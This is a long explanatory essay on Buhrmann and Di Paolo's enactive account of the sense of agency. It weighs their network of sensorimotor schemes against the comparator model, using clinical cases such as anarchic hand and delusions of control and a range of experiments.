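# Buhrmann and Di Paolo on the sense of agency as enacted sensorimotor schemes

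## The sense of agency and the comparator model

When a person reaches for a cup, they normally have an unobtrusive experience of starting and controlling the movement. Psychologists and philosophers call this experience the sense of agency. Thomas Buhrmann and Ezequiel Di Paolo, two cognitive scientists at the University of the Basque Country, proposed a new explanation of it in a paper published online in 2015 and in print in 2017. They wanted to replace the most widespread explanation, the comparator model, which holds that the sense of agency comes from the brain matching intended, predicted and actual states. Buhrmann and Di Paolo take the enactive approach, the view that mind consists in a living agent's self-maintaining activity in its world, not in internal representations. They trace the sense of agency to a self-sustaining network of bodily skills, or sensorimotor schemes, which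 each act helps to maintain. Part of their case rests on their objections to the comparator model.

### Owning, feeling and judging

Someone shoved from behind still has a sense of ownership, the feeling that their own body is moving. They lack a sense of agency, the feeling that they started the movement or control it. The two occur together in ordinary action, so distinguishing them requires a case like this one, where the movement is involuntary.

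The sense of agency has two layers. The feeling of agency is present, without reflection, while one acts. It stays in the background, and people tend to notice it only when something interrupts them or goes wrong. The judgement of agency is the explicit belief that one did, or did not do, something. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, gives an everyday case in which the two differ. An action has a result so unexpected that it does not feel like one's own doing, but one is alone in the room and concludes that one must have caused it.

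Neurological damage can separate the feeling of agency from the judgement of agency more drastically. In anarchic hand syndrome, one hand carries out complex, purposeful actions, such as turning a doorknob or scribbling with a pencil, against the patient's will. The psychologist Anthony Marcel described a man who still judged that he was the agent of his hand's actions but had lost the feeling of agency. The man disowned what his hand was doing, yet insisted that he knew he was doing it. "It just doesn't feel like me," he explained.

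### One reach for a cup

The comparator model began as a theory of how people control their movements. The psychologist Christopher Frith and colleagues extended it to the sense of agency. Applied to the cup, it runs like this:

1. The person intends to pick up the cup, and the motor system represents a desired state, with the hand closed round it.
2. A process known as the inverse model computes a motor command that should bring this state about.
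3. The command goes to the muscles. An internal copy of it, the efference copy, stays in the brain.
4. From the copy, another process, the forward model, predicts where the arm will go and what the movement will look and feel like.
5. The arm moves and sensory feedback comes in. The brain combines feedback with prediction to estimate the actual state of the arm.

The prediction earns its place because feedback is slow. A system that waited for it, as Moore points out, would correct its errors late.

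These steps allow the brain to make several comparisons. It can compare the predicted state with the desired one before the hand moves. If the forward model predicts that the hand will land to the left of the cup, the motor system can change the command in time. Frith and colleagues link the sense of being in control to a match between these two states. In their view, this match is missing in the case of the anarchic hand, because something in the surroundings triggers the command and the patient does not want the state it will lead to.

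The comparator model explains the sense of agency mainly by the comparison of predicted with actual state. If someone nudges a person's elbow during a reach, the feedback differs from the prediction and the person senses an outside cause. If the feedback matches the prediction, the person feels that they made the movement themselves. Carruthers (2010), in *The case for the comparator model*, gives a strict version of this claim, in which the sense of agency arises when, and only when, the comparator detects a match.

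Another comparison is between what the person intended and the effect in the world, such as whether the cup is in the hand or on the floor. This check is much cruder, because it needs an intention and an observation of the result but no efference copy or forward model.

The model's best-known application is to schizophrenia. Some patients have delusions of control: they make a movement, often one that an experimenter has asked for, and insist that an outside force produced it. Moore quotes a patient who said "my fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them". These patients know what they intend and do not try to stop the movement, and the arm still feels like theirs. They lack the experience of having initiated the action. Frith and colleagues blame a missing prediction. The command reaches the muscles and the arm does the right thing, but no predicted state is available for comparison,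 so the feedback arrives as it would if somebody else had lifted the arm. (Buhrmann and Di Paolo explain the same symptom without a predictor, by a scheme that has come loose from the rest of its network.)

Carruthers collects the experimental support for the model. Frith and Done had people fire a virtual gun with a joystick and hid the first two seconds of the bullet's flight. Patients with delusions of control made no more mistakes than other participants, but they were less likely to correct them during those two seconds, when they had to know without looking what their hand had done. Blakemore and colleagues used a lever to draw a piece of foam across people's palms. Most people found the strokes less tickly and less intense when they worked the lever themselves, but patients with delusions of control or related symptoms reported no difference. A missing prediction would explain both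 results.

The evidence is mixed. Carruthers concedes that several of these studies grouped patients with delusions of control together with patients who hear voices. In one experiment, patients watched a hand on a screen that might be theirs or an experimenter's. Those with the delusion tended to claim the experimenter's movements, although one would expect them to disown their own. Carruthers can explain this result, since patients without a prediction have less to check the image against, but only after the fact.

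### Is comparison enough, and is it needed?

Buhrmann and Di Paolo take many of their objections to the comparator model from Matthis Synofzik and colleagues, who criticised it in 2007 and 2008. They begin by arguing that comparison is not sufficient to establish authorship. If a person reaches for a cup and their hand closes on air, they may blame their own clumsiness or decide that somebody moved the cup, and the gap between predicted and actual state could be the same in both cases. Some other process has to attribute the mismatch to the person or to the world. Learning poses a further problem, because a forward model must learn what a given command does to the arm from movements that the command really caused. The system must therefore already distinguish its own movements from others, which is what the comparison is supposed to do.

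Neither argument looks decisive. Whom to blame for a missed cup is a question about the judgement of agency, and Carruthers, for one, defends the model only as an account of the feeling. *The Forward Model*, a 2021 review of the cerebellum's role in movement and agency, likewise attributes the feeling to prediction error and the judgement to further processing of context and belief. A system with access to its own commands may also not need labels in advance to learn. It could detect which changes reliably follow a command, since accidental ones would average out. In that case, however, much of the process of distinguishing self from world happens outside the comparator.

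The other objection is that a sense of agency does not require comparison, because people have it where no comparison can take place. Some people who have lost an arm feel that they can still move it at will. The missing arm sends no feedback, and Buhrmann and Di Paolo add that there is no efference copy either. This last claim is doubtful, since someone who tries to wiggle a phantom finger may well issue a command that no muscle receives.

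Carruthers replies that the model requires only a representation of feedback, which can be false. When an amputee named Tom was touched on the cheek with a cotton swab, he also felt it on his missing thumb. The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran attributes this to signals from the face spreading into the neighbouring patch of cortex that used to serve the hand. If the motor system treats such signals as feedback from the missing limb, the comparator can check them against the forward model's predictions, and the forward model never learns to stop predicting. This accounts for false feedback about touch, but Carruthers leaves open how false feedback about position and movement might arise, which a waving phantom would also require.

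The distinction between representing feedback and being aware of it also answers a weaker objection. Fourneret and Jeannerod had people draw a straight line with a hidden hand while the screen showed the line bent by a few degrees. People compensated for bends of 5 or 10 degrees without noticing them, and nobody felt that the movement was alien. They were unaware of what their hand was doing, but their motor system used that information, which is all the model requires. Carruthers also cites a case that supports the model. I.W., a man who had lost touch and the sense of where his limbs are, told a story with his hands behind a screen. He made 14 gestures in 20 seconds before he announced that he was starting to use his hands. With no feedback, he apparently had no sense of agency for those gestures.

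The most vivid case against the model is the "helping hands" experiment by Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman, in *Vicarious Agency* (2004). Each participant stood in front of a mirror with both arms hidden under a smock. A helper hidden behind them put gloved arms through the sleeves, where the participant's own arms should have appeared. Over three and a half minutes, the helper carried out 26 recorded instructions, such as waving hello or giving the OK sign. Sixteen participants heard the instructions through headphones and 17 heard nothing. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 7, how much control they had felt over the arms and how much they had consciously willed them to move. The average rating was 3.00 for those who heard the instructions and 2.05 for those who did not.

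Both averages lie below the midpoint of the scale, although Buhrmann and Di Paolo describe the participants as experiencing high degrees of agency. In a second experiment, with 137 people, the averages were 2.46 with correct previews, 1.74 with no previews and 1.77 with wrong previews. Previews therefore increased the sense of agency only when they were correct, and the increase was modest and from a low level.

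Buhrmann and Di Paolo's assumption that no efference copy was involved is also unsafe, because Wegner and colleagues noticed some participants making small movements under the smock. In a third experiment they asked one group to mimic the instructions slightly, and this group gave the highest ratings, averaging 2.87. Mimicry was probably not essential, though, because people who tapped their legs instead still averaged 2.32, compared with 1.76 for those without a preview. That difference just missed conventional significance (p = 0.06). In all three experiments, participants gave their ratings in a questionnaire afterwards, so the ratings may reflect judgements more than feelings.

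### One cue among several

In light of cases like these, Synofzik and colleagues proposed that the feeling of agency comes from weighing many cues: efference copies, feedback from the different senses, how well these agree, and whether the result fits the intention. The weights shift with the task, the context and the person. Beliefs and background knowledge then turn the feeling into a judgement. On this view the comparator still contributes, but other cues can outweigh it.

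Moore, who defends a similar theory, adds that the more reliable cue gets the most weight. His evidence comes from intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. When a key press was likely to produce a tone, people perceived the press as shifted in time towards the tone even on trials where no tone came, which suggests prediction. When the tone was less likely, the shift appeared only on trials where the tone sounded.

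Carruthers admits that the comparator model needs some way of weighting the senses. The model can explain why patients with parietal lobe damage keep their sense of agency only if a match in vision is enough. But in experiments by Sato and Yasuda, an unexpected tone after a button press lowered people's ratings of having produced the tone, even though everything they saw was as usual. The model doesn't specify which sense counts in which situation. Weights would solve this problem, but a theorist who can set them after seeing the data can fit any result, so Carruthers suspects that the multi-cue theory is untestable. Moore's reliability rule is a partial answer, because an experimenter can make a cue more or less reliable and predict the effect.

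This dispute has limited bearing on Buhrmann and Di Paolo's account. They allow that the brain may compare signals while carrying out a scheme, but they deny that the sense of agency consists in such a comparison.

### The thermostat

That denial rests on a different kind of argument. If the sense of agency were just comparing the signals and registering the size of the mismatch, then anything that did this would have a sense of agency. Thermostats and simple robots also compare signals, and nobody believes that they experience themselves as agents. So the comparison is not the experience itself, and at most helps make it possible in a creature that can have experiences.

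The thermostat is a slightly careless example, since it compares a measured temperature with a set one and predicts nothing. A robot with a forward model would be a better one. Even then, the argument refutes only the claim that comparison fully explains the sense of agency, and it is hard to find a comparator theorist who says that. *What makes us conscious of our own agency?*, a later paper by Carruthers, describes the standard accounts as listing the mental representations and computations that cause a sense of agency, which is itself another representation in the chain. Someone who holds such an account can say that the comparison explains why a conscious creature feels that it did one thing and not another, and leave open why it is conscious at all.

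As Buhrmann and Di Paolo read them, Synofzik and colleagues propose that the brain forms a non-conceptual representation of an action's "mineness" and passes it on to other systems. Buhrmann and Di Paolo think this leaves too much to be explained elsewhere. They object that the proposal helps only if one already accepts that experiences are representations, and that it does not say who is having the experience. The objection seems fair, but it applies to a whole family of theories of consciousness, and their own network of schemes has to meet the same demand.

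### The model since 2014

The comparator model holds up well as a theory of motor control. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, a 2018 review, describes it as less clear whether the model also explains the sense of agency, and even Carruthers came to acknowledge a growing unease about it. Much of the recent criticism comes from experimenters with no commitment to the enactive approach, who question whether the prediction contributes to the sense of agency at all.

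The sense of agency seems to depend partly on how easily an action is chosen, before there is any feedback to compare. Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard (2014), in *From action intentions to action effects*, review experiments in which people pressed a left or right key in response to an arrow, and a coloured patch then appeared. Just before the arrow, another arrow pointing the same or the opposite way appeared too briefly to see. People reported more control over the colours when the hidden arrow matched their response, even though they could predict the colours no better. The matching arrow had made the response easier to choose. Christensen and Grunbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, object that most experiments test agency over outside events, such as tones, although the comparator model grew out of research on bodily movement. They argue that the mere presence of a motor signal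 explains the sense of agency for movement as well as a comparison does, and more simply.

*Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test so far. In each of two experiments, 16 people tried to send an invisible cursor into a target on a screen by moving a pen across a tablet in one quick stroke. A cover hid their arms. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but on some trials the colour was false. Participants occasionally rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible they felt for the colour.

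The theories predict different agency ratings when the colour is false. If agency depends on a match between prediction and feedback, a person whose stroke missed should feel little agency when the target turns green, because the motor system predicted a miss. The same person should feel more agency when it turns red. If agency depends on a match between goal and feedback, ratings should be high for green and low for red, however the hand moved.

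The results strongly favoured goals over the comparator model. In the first experiment, the estimated effect of reaching the goal was 10.41, while the effect the comparator model predicts was −1.87, slightly in the wrong direction. The Bayes factor, which expresses how much better one model accounts for the data than the other, was about 10^116 in favour of goals. The strokes in that experiment had missed only narrowly, so the second experiment allowed false feedback on wider misses. For the narrowest of these, the goal and comparator estimates were 19.25 and 0.62 respectively. For misses of 80 to 120 pixels, they were 19.21 and 6.85, and the evidence still overwhelmingly favoured goals.

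A defender of the comparator can say that the forward model was too imprecise to register the misses, in which case it would have predicted a hit and both theories would predict the same ratings. Schreiner and colleagues answer that such vague predictions would be of little use, and that the distance of a miss made no further difference to the ratings once they accounted for colour. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because they have no independent sign that the participants' motor systems detected the misses. People usually slow down after an error they have registered, but the experimenters looked for such slowing and found none. They also grant that people may like to take credit for success, which would produce the same pattern. And a rating of responsibility for a colour may be closer to a judgement than to a feeling.

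If the result holds up, it removes the efference copy from the explanation but leaves open a comparison between the goal and the outcome, a crude check on whether the cup ended up in the hand. Buhrmann and Di Paolo would still have to argue against that comparison.

*Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025) pools 75 studies of intentional binding and, separately, 48 brain-imaging studies of agency. In the binding studies, the perceived time of the action shifted modestly, and it shifted more when the action was more voluntary. The perceived time of the outcome shifted by a large amount, which also depended on the delay, the sense involved and whether the outcome was pleasant. The imaging studies point to a motor network that responds to volition and wider networks that respond to the other factors. Both motor and non-motor processes therefore contribute to the sense of agency,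 broadly as a multi-cue theory would predict.

Lukitsch (2025), in *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action*, instead revises the model, starting from predictive processing, the theory that the brain works throughout by making predictions and reducing their errors. In the older model, another process issues a command and the forward model receives a copy of it. In the revised version, the prediction is itself the command. For example, the brain predicts that the hand will be at the cup, and the arm moves to make the prediction true. There is no separate copy, and the experience of agency is part of producing the action, whereas in the older model it was more like watching oneself act.

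Lukitsch also attributes the sense of agency to cancelling errors over time rather than to a perfect match at one moment. On this account, a driver constantly correcting on a slippery road in heavy rain has a stronger sense of agency than one on an empty motorway in the sun, and in delusions of control the errors persist whatever the person does. The paper is theoretical, and its main purpose is to explain the sense of agency over both thoughts and bodily movements with one mechanism. But it drops the idea in the old model that Buhrmann and Di Paolo attacked hardest, that people learn of their own agency by checking, and it moves some way towards their view that agency lies in meeting and overcoming disturbances.

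## Sensorimotor schemes and the agent they form

Buhrmann and Di Paolo build their alternative on a theory of perception. In 2001 the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë argued that people see by exploring the world skilfully, with a practical grasp of how sensation changes as they move, rather than by constructing a picture of the world in the brain. O'Regan and Noë called these regular changes sensorimotor contingencies. For example, the projection of a horizontal line on the retina stays straight when someone's gaze travels along the line, but bends into an arc when their gaze shifts above it. In hearing, turning the head changes the delay between a sound's arrival at one ear and at the other. On this theory, seeing feels different from hearing because the two involve different regularities.

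Studies of sensory substitution give the theory some support. In early experiments, a device turned camera images into patterns of vibration on the user's back. Di Paolo, Barandiaran and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to perceive in the sensorimotor approach*, report that people who only received the vibrations did not learn to perceive anything new, while those who moved the camera themselves began within days to sense the world in something like a visual way. So people apparently have to act to learn a new way of perceiving. O'Regan and Noë make the stronger claim that perceiving consists in skilled activity, but the results are also compatible with the view that action merely trains the brain.

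### From contingencies to schemes

Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013), in *A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies*, argue that the term "sensorimotor contingency" covers several different things, and they use mathematics to separate them. They treat the agent and its environment as coupled systems, each of which affects how the other changes. Five variables form a loop:

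1. The environment, **e**, changes by its own dynamics and with the position and posture of the body, **p**.
2. The environment acts on the sensors, whose state, **s**, also depends on what is going on inside the agent.
3. The sensors alter the agent's internal state, **a**, which includes its neural activity.
4. The internal state drives the motor signals, **m**. In symbols, **ṁ** = *M*(**a**), where the dot stands for a rate of change.
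5. The motor signals move the body, which changes **p** and so the environment again.

Deleting the equation in step 4 opens the loop, so the motor signals can take any value. What remains is a general relation between movement and sensation, *f*(**s**, **m**) = 0, which is the same for every agent with that kind of body in that environment, whatever the agent is doing. Most of O'Regan and Noë's examples are of this kind. For someone holding a sponge between finger and thumb, part of this relation is that pressure on the skin rises as the grip closes.

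Once the loop is closed, what the person does matters too. For example, a person might squeeze until the sponge resists, let go, and squeeze again. The general relation between grip and pressure does not dictate this rhythm. If they use it to tell soft sponges from hard ones, by how far their fingers travel before the sponge resists, it is a sensorimotor coordination, a reliable pattern that contributes to a task. A sensorimotor scheme organises several coordinations to accomplish a task, and some ways of organising them are better than others by some standard. A worker who sorts thousands of sponges a day, for instance, has to balance speed against accuracy.

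Buhrmann and colleagues tried out these distinctions on a simulated agent with a very small neural network. The agent moved along a line past bell-shaped objects, which it detected with a single distance sensor, and had to approach narrow shapes and avoid wide ones. No single reading could distinguish the shapes. The best agent swept back and forth over a narrow shape until it settled near the peak, but moved away from a wide one. To explain this, the researchers needed both the network's internal dynamics and the general relation between movement and sensation. However, they had set the task and the standard of success themselves, and had artificially evolved networks to meet that standard. They deliberately left open where an agent's own standards might come from.

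The theory of contingencies can explain why softness feels different from hardness, but it also fails to explain why there is anyone to feel either. The philosopher Evan Thompson raised this objection in 2005, and Buhrmann and Di Paolo accept it. They deny, for example, that a self-guiding missile sees the plane it tracks. They also think that defining experience as a relation between an experiencer and the world doesn't help, because one still has to say what an experiencer is.

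### Three conditions for agency

Buhrmann and Di Paolo begin with a definition of the simplest kind of agent. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set three conditions that they consider necessary and jointly sufficient, and show how a single cell can meet them.

An agent must first be an individual. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a workplace only because somebody treats them as one. If every individual needed an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, that observer would need another, and so on without end. A cell marks itself off, because its chemical reactions produce the membrane that holds them together and the catalysts they need. Each process in the network depends on at least one other and enables at least one other. The processes are also precarious, meaning that each would run down if isolated from the network.

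The next condition is interactional asymmetry: the agent must actively modulate its exchanges with the environment. Barandiaran and colleagues considered defining this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. They also considered statistical measures of influence. But a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it differ physically only for a split second, and only the diver acts. They settled on a weaker idea, which they express in three equations:

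d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>*T*</sub>(*S*)

Here *S* is the state of the agent, *E* is the state of the environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions under which they interact. The first two equations are symmetrical, since the agent and the environment affect each other. The third introduces the asymmetry. During some interval *T*, though not necessarily all the time, the agent's own state changes *p*, which stands for some of the conditions in *Q*. For example, the diver goes from standing on rock to free fall by pushing with their legs.

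The last condition is normativity, which means that the interaction can succeed or fail by the agent's own standards. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of their tremors, but the tremors serve no norm and are not actions. A bacterium that swims towards sugar does act, because it needs the sugar to keep its network of reactions going and can fail to get it. A planet, by contrast, cannot fail to follow the laws of physics. It is also not enough for a norm to be satisfied, since a kitten needs to stay warm, but if its mother warms it, the mother is the agent.

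### From cells to habits

Biological survival leaves much of human behaviour unexplained. Segundo-Ortin (2020) points out in *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* that if people were only biological agents, they would care only about what mattered for staying alive, and they would never smoke. Buhrmann and Di Paolo therefore propose a further kind, sensorimotor agency, which belongs to a self-sustaining network of schemes. They developed the idea at length with Barandiaran in the book *Sensorimotor Life* (2017).

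Schemes are precarious because skills and habits tend to decay without use. Using a habit strengthens it and makes further use more likely. Schemes also support one another. Picking up one's keys is part of both going to work and going out for milk, so each outing relies on the scheme and helps to maintain it. The philosopher John Dewey thought that such links also keep habits from becoming rigid, because a habit that has to work with others must remain open to change. Buhrmann and Di Paolo identify the sensorimotor agent with the network of schemes that protect one another in these ways.

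The network's norms are coherence and stability. A scheme can suit its situation well or badly, and two schemes can conflict. Buhrmann and Di Paolo consider the conditions of asymmetry and normativity met when the network responds to these problems by changing in ways that preserve it. They take their account of these changes from the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget, who called the process equilibration.

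### The baby's bottle

In Piaget's terms, a scheme assimilates part of the world by incorporating it into an activity that already works. When it can't do this, the scheme has to change, or accommodate. Equilibration is the continuing interplay of assimilation and accommodation, through which schemes adjust until they fit the world and one another.

A baby drinking from a bottle latches on to the teat, suckles, swallows and starts again. Di Paolo and colleagues write such a cycle as A × A′ → B × B′ → C × C′ → A × A′. Here A, B and C can stand for latching, suckling and swallowing, and A′, B′ and C′ for what the environment contributes at each stage, such as the shape of the teat and the flow of milk. Each letter covers a class of similar patterns, since no baby latches on in exactly the same way twice.

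A assimilates A′ when two conditions hold:

- The stability condition: when a sensorimotor pattern *a* in A occurs together with an environmental pattern *a*′ in A′, the two stabilise each other, so that the coupled system produces no states outside A and A′.
- The transition condition: if any such *a* and *a*′ occur together, they lead in time to a pattern *b* in B and an environmental pattern *b*′ in B′, where B × B′ is the next stage of the cycle.

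Taken literally, these conditions conflict, since a system that never left A could not move on to B. Di Paolo and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing a coordination to be either metastable, meaning that it lasts for a while and then ends, or a reliable passing phase.

If the teat has changed shape, the baby cannot keep hold of it. The pattern leaves A, which violates the stability condition. Piaget's word for this kind of breakdown is an obstacle. If the bottle is empty, the baby can latch on perfectly well, but the next stage does not follow. This violates the transition condition, and the breakdown is a lacuna. (Buhrmann and Di Paolo put the gap between latching and suckling. It would be more natural to put it between suckling and swallowing, since a baby can suckle at an empty bottle.)

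The difference between an obstacle and a lacuna depends on where one stage ends and the next begins. Di Paolo and colleagues concede that their equations do not determine this division and that the agent or an observer must supply it. If latching and suckling counted as a single coordination, a failure to get from one to the other would be an obstacle rather than a lacuna. The distinction matters for Buhrmann and Di Paolo because they link the two breakdowns to different disturbances in the feeling of agency.

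A breakdown may start in the baby or in the world, but the baby encounters only the disruption. Unless the world happens to change back, the baby can resume drinking only if something in it changes in a more lasting way. It might learn a new way of holding the teat, and its suckling scheme might divide into one for the breast and one for the bottle. Piaget thought that schemes also adjust to one another and to the whole repertoire. A baby that tries to suckle at a puppet may end up with separate schemes for things to suck and things to grasp or chew. Every repertoire will always need further adjustment. On this account, whatever can be equilibrated is good for the sensorimotor agent, and whatever causes tension or instability is bad for it.

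### Is the network an individual?

Researchers disagree about whether agency requires life. Mossio, a philosopher of biology, defines agency as a capacity of autonomous living beings. Barandiaran and colleagues regard life as sufficient for agency but not necessary. They include sensorimotor loops and social habits among the processes that could form a self-sustaining network. Computer modelling suggests that this idea is at least coherent. In *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, Egbert (2018) simulated a simple robot and argued that some structures in its sensorimotor activity qualified as individuals and adapted to changes in ways that helped them persist. But a simulation cannot show that human habits form such structures.

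There are reasons to doubt that they do. The reactions in a cell depend on one another so closely that when the network fails, they all fail. Habits are much more loosely connected. Someone who stops driving to work may lose a few routines but still cooks, types and climbs stairs. Some skills also outlast long disuse, and people who have not cycled for years can usually still ride. A defender can reply that habits decay more slowly, and that the network need not contain every skill a person has. Even so, it is clear when a cell's network has ended, but hard to say what would count as the end of a network of habits while the body lived on.

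The boundary of the network is a harder problem. The definition does not require a physical boundary like a cell's membrane. Instead, a process belongs to the individual if it and the network depend on each other, and to the environment if the dependence runs only one way. This rule gives odd results for habits. Breastfeeding depends on the mother's milk, and her supply dwindles if the baby stops suckling, so her milk production seems to be part of the baby's sensorimotor agent. Barandiaran and colleagues allow self-sustaining networks to overlap in their material, so they could say that mother and baby also form a larger individual. But then the definition no longer picks out a single agent where we would ordinarily count one.

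Two published reservations stem from the same difficulty. Ramírez-Vizcaya (2022), reviewing *Sensorimotor Life* in *A world-involving theory of agency*, finds its account of perception compelling and its theory of agency thought-provoking, but thinks that enactive theorists need to clarify their notion of the environment. Segundo-Ortin observes that in the book a scheme includes the environment as well as the body. The bottle is part of the drinking scheme, and agency belongs to the relation between a system and its surroundings. He argues that the theory must therefore explain how the agent gets access to the features of the world that complete its schemes, and that it has not yet done so.

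To fill this gap, Segundo-Ortin turns to ecological psychology, the school founded by James Gibson, which holds that patterns in light and sound directly specify what an animal can do. As a car approaches an obstacle, for example, the obstacle's image expands in the driver's eye at a rate that specifies the time left before collision. The driver can use this information to brake without calculating distance or speed. Segundo-Ortin thinks that schemes explain which opportunities a person tends to act on, and that ecological information explains how they can do so without internal representations.

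Buhrmann and Di Paolo could reply that access needs no separate explanation, because the stability condition already describes agent and world as fitting together. But this states that the driver's braking fits the approaching obstacle without explaining how. Di Paolo himself has written that an agent's powers and sensitivities are only half of the story, and the other half is access to suitable conditions around it. In *Sensorimotor Life*, he and his co-authors distrust Gibson's talk of picking up information, which sounds to them like information processing. Segundo-Ortin answers that Gibson meant detecting a pattern in one's surroundings, with nothing transmitted to the brain for decoding. If he is right, the theory can accept his addition without giving up much, though the boundary of the agent would still be unclear.

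### Do norms bring a point of view?

Buhrmann and Di Paolo need the network to be more than an individual, because they want it to be the subject that has the sense of agency. They argue that a sensorimotor agent has an intrinsic concern for its own stability and evaluates conditions as good or bad for itself. They conclude that it has a subjective perspective and can be said to have experiences. They follow Thompson and the philosopher Hans Jonas, who traced the beginnings of subjectivity to the fact that even the simplest organism must keep acting to stay alive.

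The argument depends on two meanings of "perspective". In one, a system has a perspective if things can be better or worse for its continued existence. Sugar is good for a bacterium in this sense, and a changed teat is bad for a baby's drinking scheme. In the other, a system has a perspective if there is something it is like to be that system. The three conditions establish at most a perspective of the first kind. Words such as "concern" and "evaluate" make the second seem to follow more easily than it does, because in ordinary use they already imply a mind. Someone can accept everything Barandiaran and colleagues say about a bacterium's agency and still doubt that it feels anything.

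Buhrmann and Di Paolo reply that they want an account of natural processes that fits descriptions of lived experience, not a reduction of experience to those processes. By that standard, they don't have to derive feeling from organisation. But a comparator theorist could say the same, which weakens their complaint that the comparator model leaves experience unexplained. Their account still has an advantage over the comparator model in identifying who is having the experience, since a network of schemes is at least a candidate and a comparison of signals is not. However, it does not explain why such a network would experience anything.

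## How enacting a scheme gives rise to the feeling of agency

Buhrmann and Di Paolo think that when someone picks up their keys, the act is theirs because it helps to sustain the network of sensorimotor schemes that constitutes the person. In their words, "the enactment of the act asserts the agency of the agent." On this view, the person has nothing to check to learn that they are acting. According to the comparator model, people learn this by comparing the predicted and actual sensory results of their movements.

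The feeling of agency still requires a fit, but between the person and the situation rather than between signals in the brain. A basketball player can dribble as long as the arm, the ball and the floor together meet the stability and transition conditions. The feeling of agency is then an unobtrusive aspect of the dribbling. Buhrmann and Di Paolo count this feeling as part of the action, not as an observation of it. They contrast it with a perception, which is correct if it fits the world. An action is meant to make the world fit it, and can succeed or fail.

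Anarchic hand syndrome shows that enacting a scheme is not enough to produce the feeling of agency. Turning a doorknob is a well-practised scheme, yet the patient doesn't feel that the action is their own. Buhrmann and Di Paolo can accommodate this case because they also require the scheme to cohere with the rest of the network of schemes. Much of their theory depends on this requirement, which makes the ownership of an act a matter of degree.

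### From dribbling to the tennis return

Buhrmann and Di Paolo match each aspect of the experience to a process in the network:

| Experience | Process | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet control | Schemes fit the situation and nothing breaks down | Dribbling smoothly |
| Loss of control | Obstacle: a coordination cannot be sustained | The ball is deflated or the arm is injured |
| Loss of the outcome | Lacuna: a coordination goes ahead but the next stage does not follow | The ball hits a loose floorboard and does not come back |
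| Effort | Re-equilibration: the person corrects disturbances until the activity runs smoothly | Starting a long copy-and-paste task |
| Intention | Selection of a scheme | Being ready to return a serve |
| Initiation | Commitment to the selected scheme | Starting the stroke |

They add that adjustments between schemes, as opposed to adjustments to the present situation, may underlie a longer-lasting sense of being generally competent.

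The dribbling examples are less distinct than the table suggests. A player can push a deflated ball down in the usual way, and it will fail to bounce back, just as a ball does on a loose floorboard. The injured arm is a better example of an obstacle, because the pushing itself goes wrong.

To explain intention and initiation, Buhrmann and Di Paolo need to explain why one scheme is enacted rather than another. Someone at a desk could reach for a glass of water or for the mouse, to open a new email. Each scheme has a supporting pattern of activity in the brain and body. Thirst and the sight of the glass strengthen one pattern, and the arrival of the email strengthens the other. In the simplest version, the first pattern to pass a threshold engages the muscles. People can also influence the competition between patterns, for instance by rearranging their desk or talking themselves into an action.

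A tennis player who intends to return a serve has selected a scheme but not yet carried it out. The player is physically ready for a certain kind of movement and remains sensitive to how the ball might come and how the opponent might respond. Buhrmann and Di Paolo identify the experience of intending with this range of open possibilities. When the stroke begins, the range narrows, and the return may already prepare the player's next move towards the net. They call this narrowing "commitment" and identify it with the experience of initiating the action.

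Researchers have measured commitment in simulated agents. Hiroyuki Iizuka and Di Paolo stopped a simulation just before the agent chose between two behaviours, then varied the agent's surroundings. The more these changes affected the choice, the less committed the agent had been. In similar work, Randall Beer found that commitment can rise and fall before a choice instead of growing steadily. The notion is therefore precise enough to study, but these studies don't show that people experience commitment. People often don't notice one part of the body preparing for what another is about to do.

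### A scheme that comes loose

Buhrmann and Di Paolo can explain delusions of control without assuming that a prediction is missing. On their account, the patient's scheme runs as it should but no longer has its usual effects on the rest of the network, such as preparing the schemes that normally follow. They identify the experience of initiation with those effects, so the patient loses the experience while the movement remains intact.

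They infer that such patients may have trouble with rapid sequences of unusual actions, because one action would not reliably prepare the next. They knew of no direct test, but cite an experiment on grip as partial support. Delevoye-Turrell, Giersch and Danion (2003), in *Abnormal Sequencing of Motor Actions in Patients With Schizophrenia*, compared 16 patients with 16 healthy people on three tasks:

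- Lifting an object that weighed between 450 and 880 grams and had a surface of sandpaper, cotton or silk.
- Hitting a pendulum with a hand-held object, just hard enough to swing it to a target height.
- Holding the object still while the pendulum swung into it.

All three tasks require people to tighten their grip in anticipation. Lifting and hitting also require them to coordinate the grip with an arm movement, and the patients had difficulty only with these two. When lifting, they took longer between tightening their grip and raising the object, and often pressed it down first. When hitting, they tightened their grip too late, although they swung the pendulum as accurately as the healthy participants. When they only had to resist the pendulum, their timing was normal. They also adjusted their grip to the object's weight and slipperiness as well as the healthy participants did. The researchers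 concluded that schizophrenia disrupts the sequencing of movements rather than prediction in general.

This is weak support for the enactive explanation. The researchers did not report selecting patients for delusions of control, and they did not ask how the movements felt. Lifting something at one's own pace is also neither rapid nor unusual. The result may even be a problem for Buhrmann and Di Paolo, who expect each scheme to run normally and the trouble to lie in the links between schemes, whereas gripping and raising an object look more like two stages of one scheme.

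The evidence doesn't clearly favor the comparator model. *A deficit in the adjustment of grip force responses in schizophrenia* (2002), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports an experiment in which people resisted collisions that either they or someone else had caused. Patients, like healthy people, matched their grip more closely to the force of the impact when they had caused the collision themselves. Causing it should not have helped them if they had no efference copy. Unlike healthy people, however, they did not also become more efficient in how much force they used overall.

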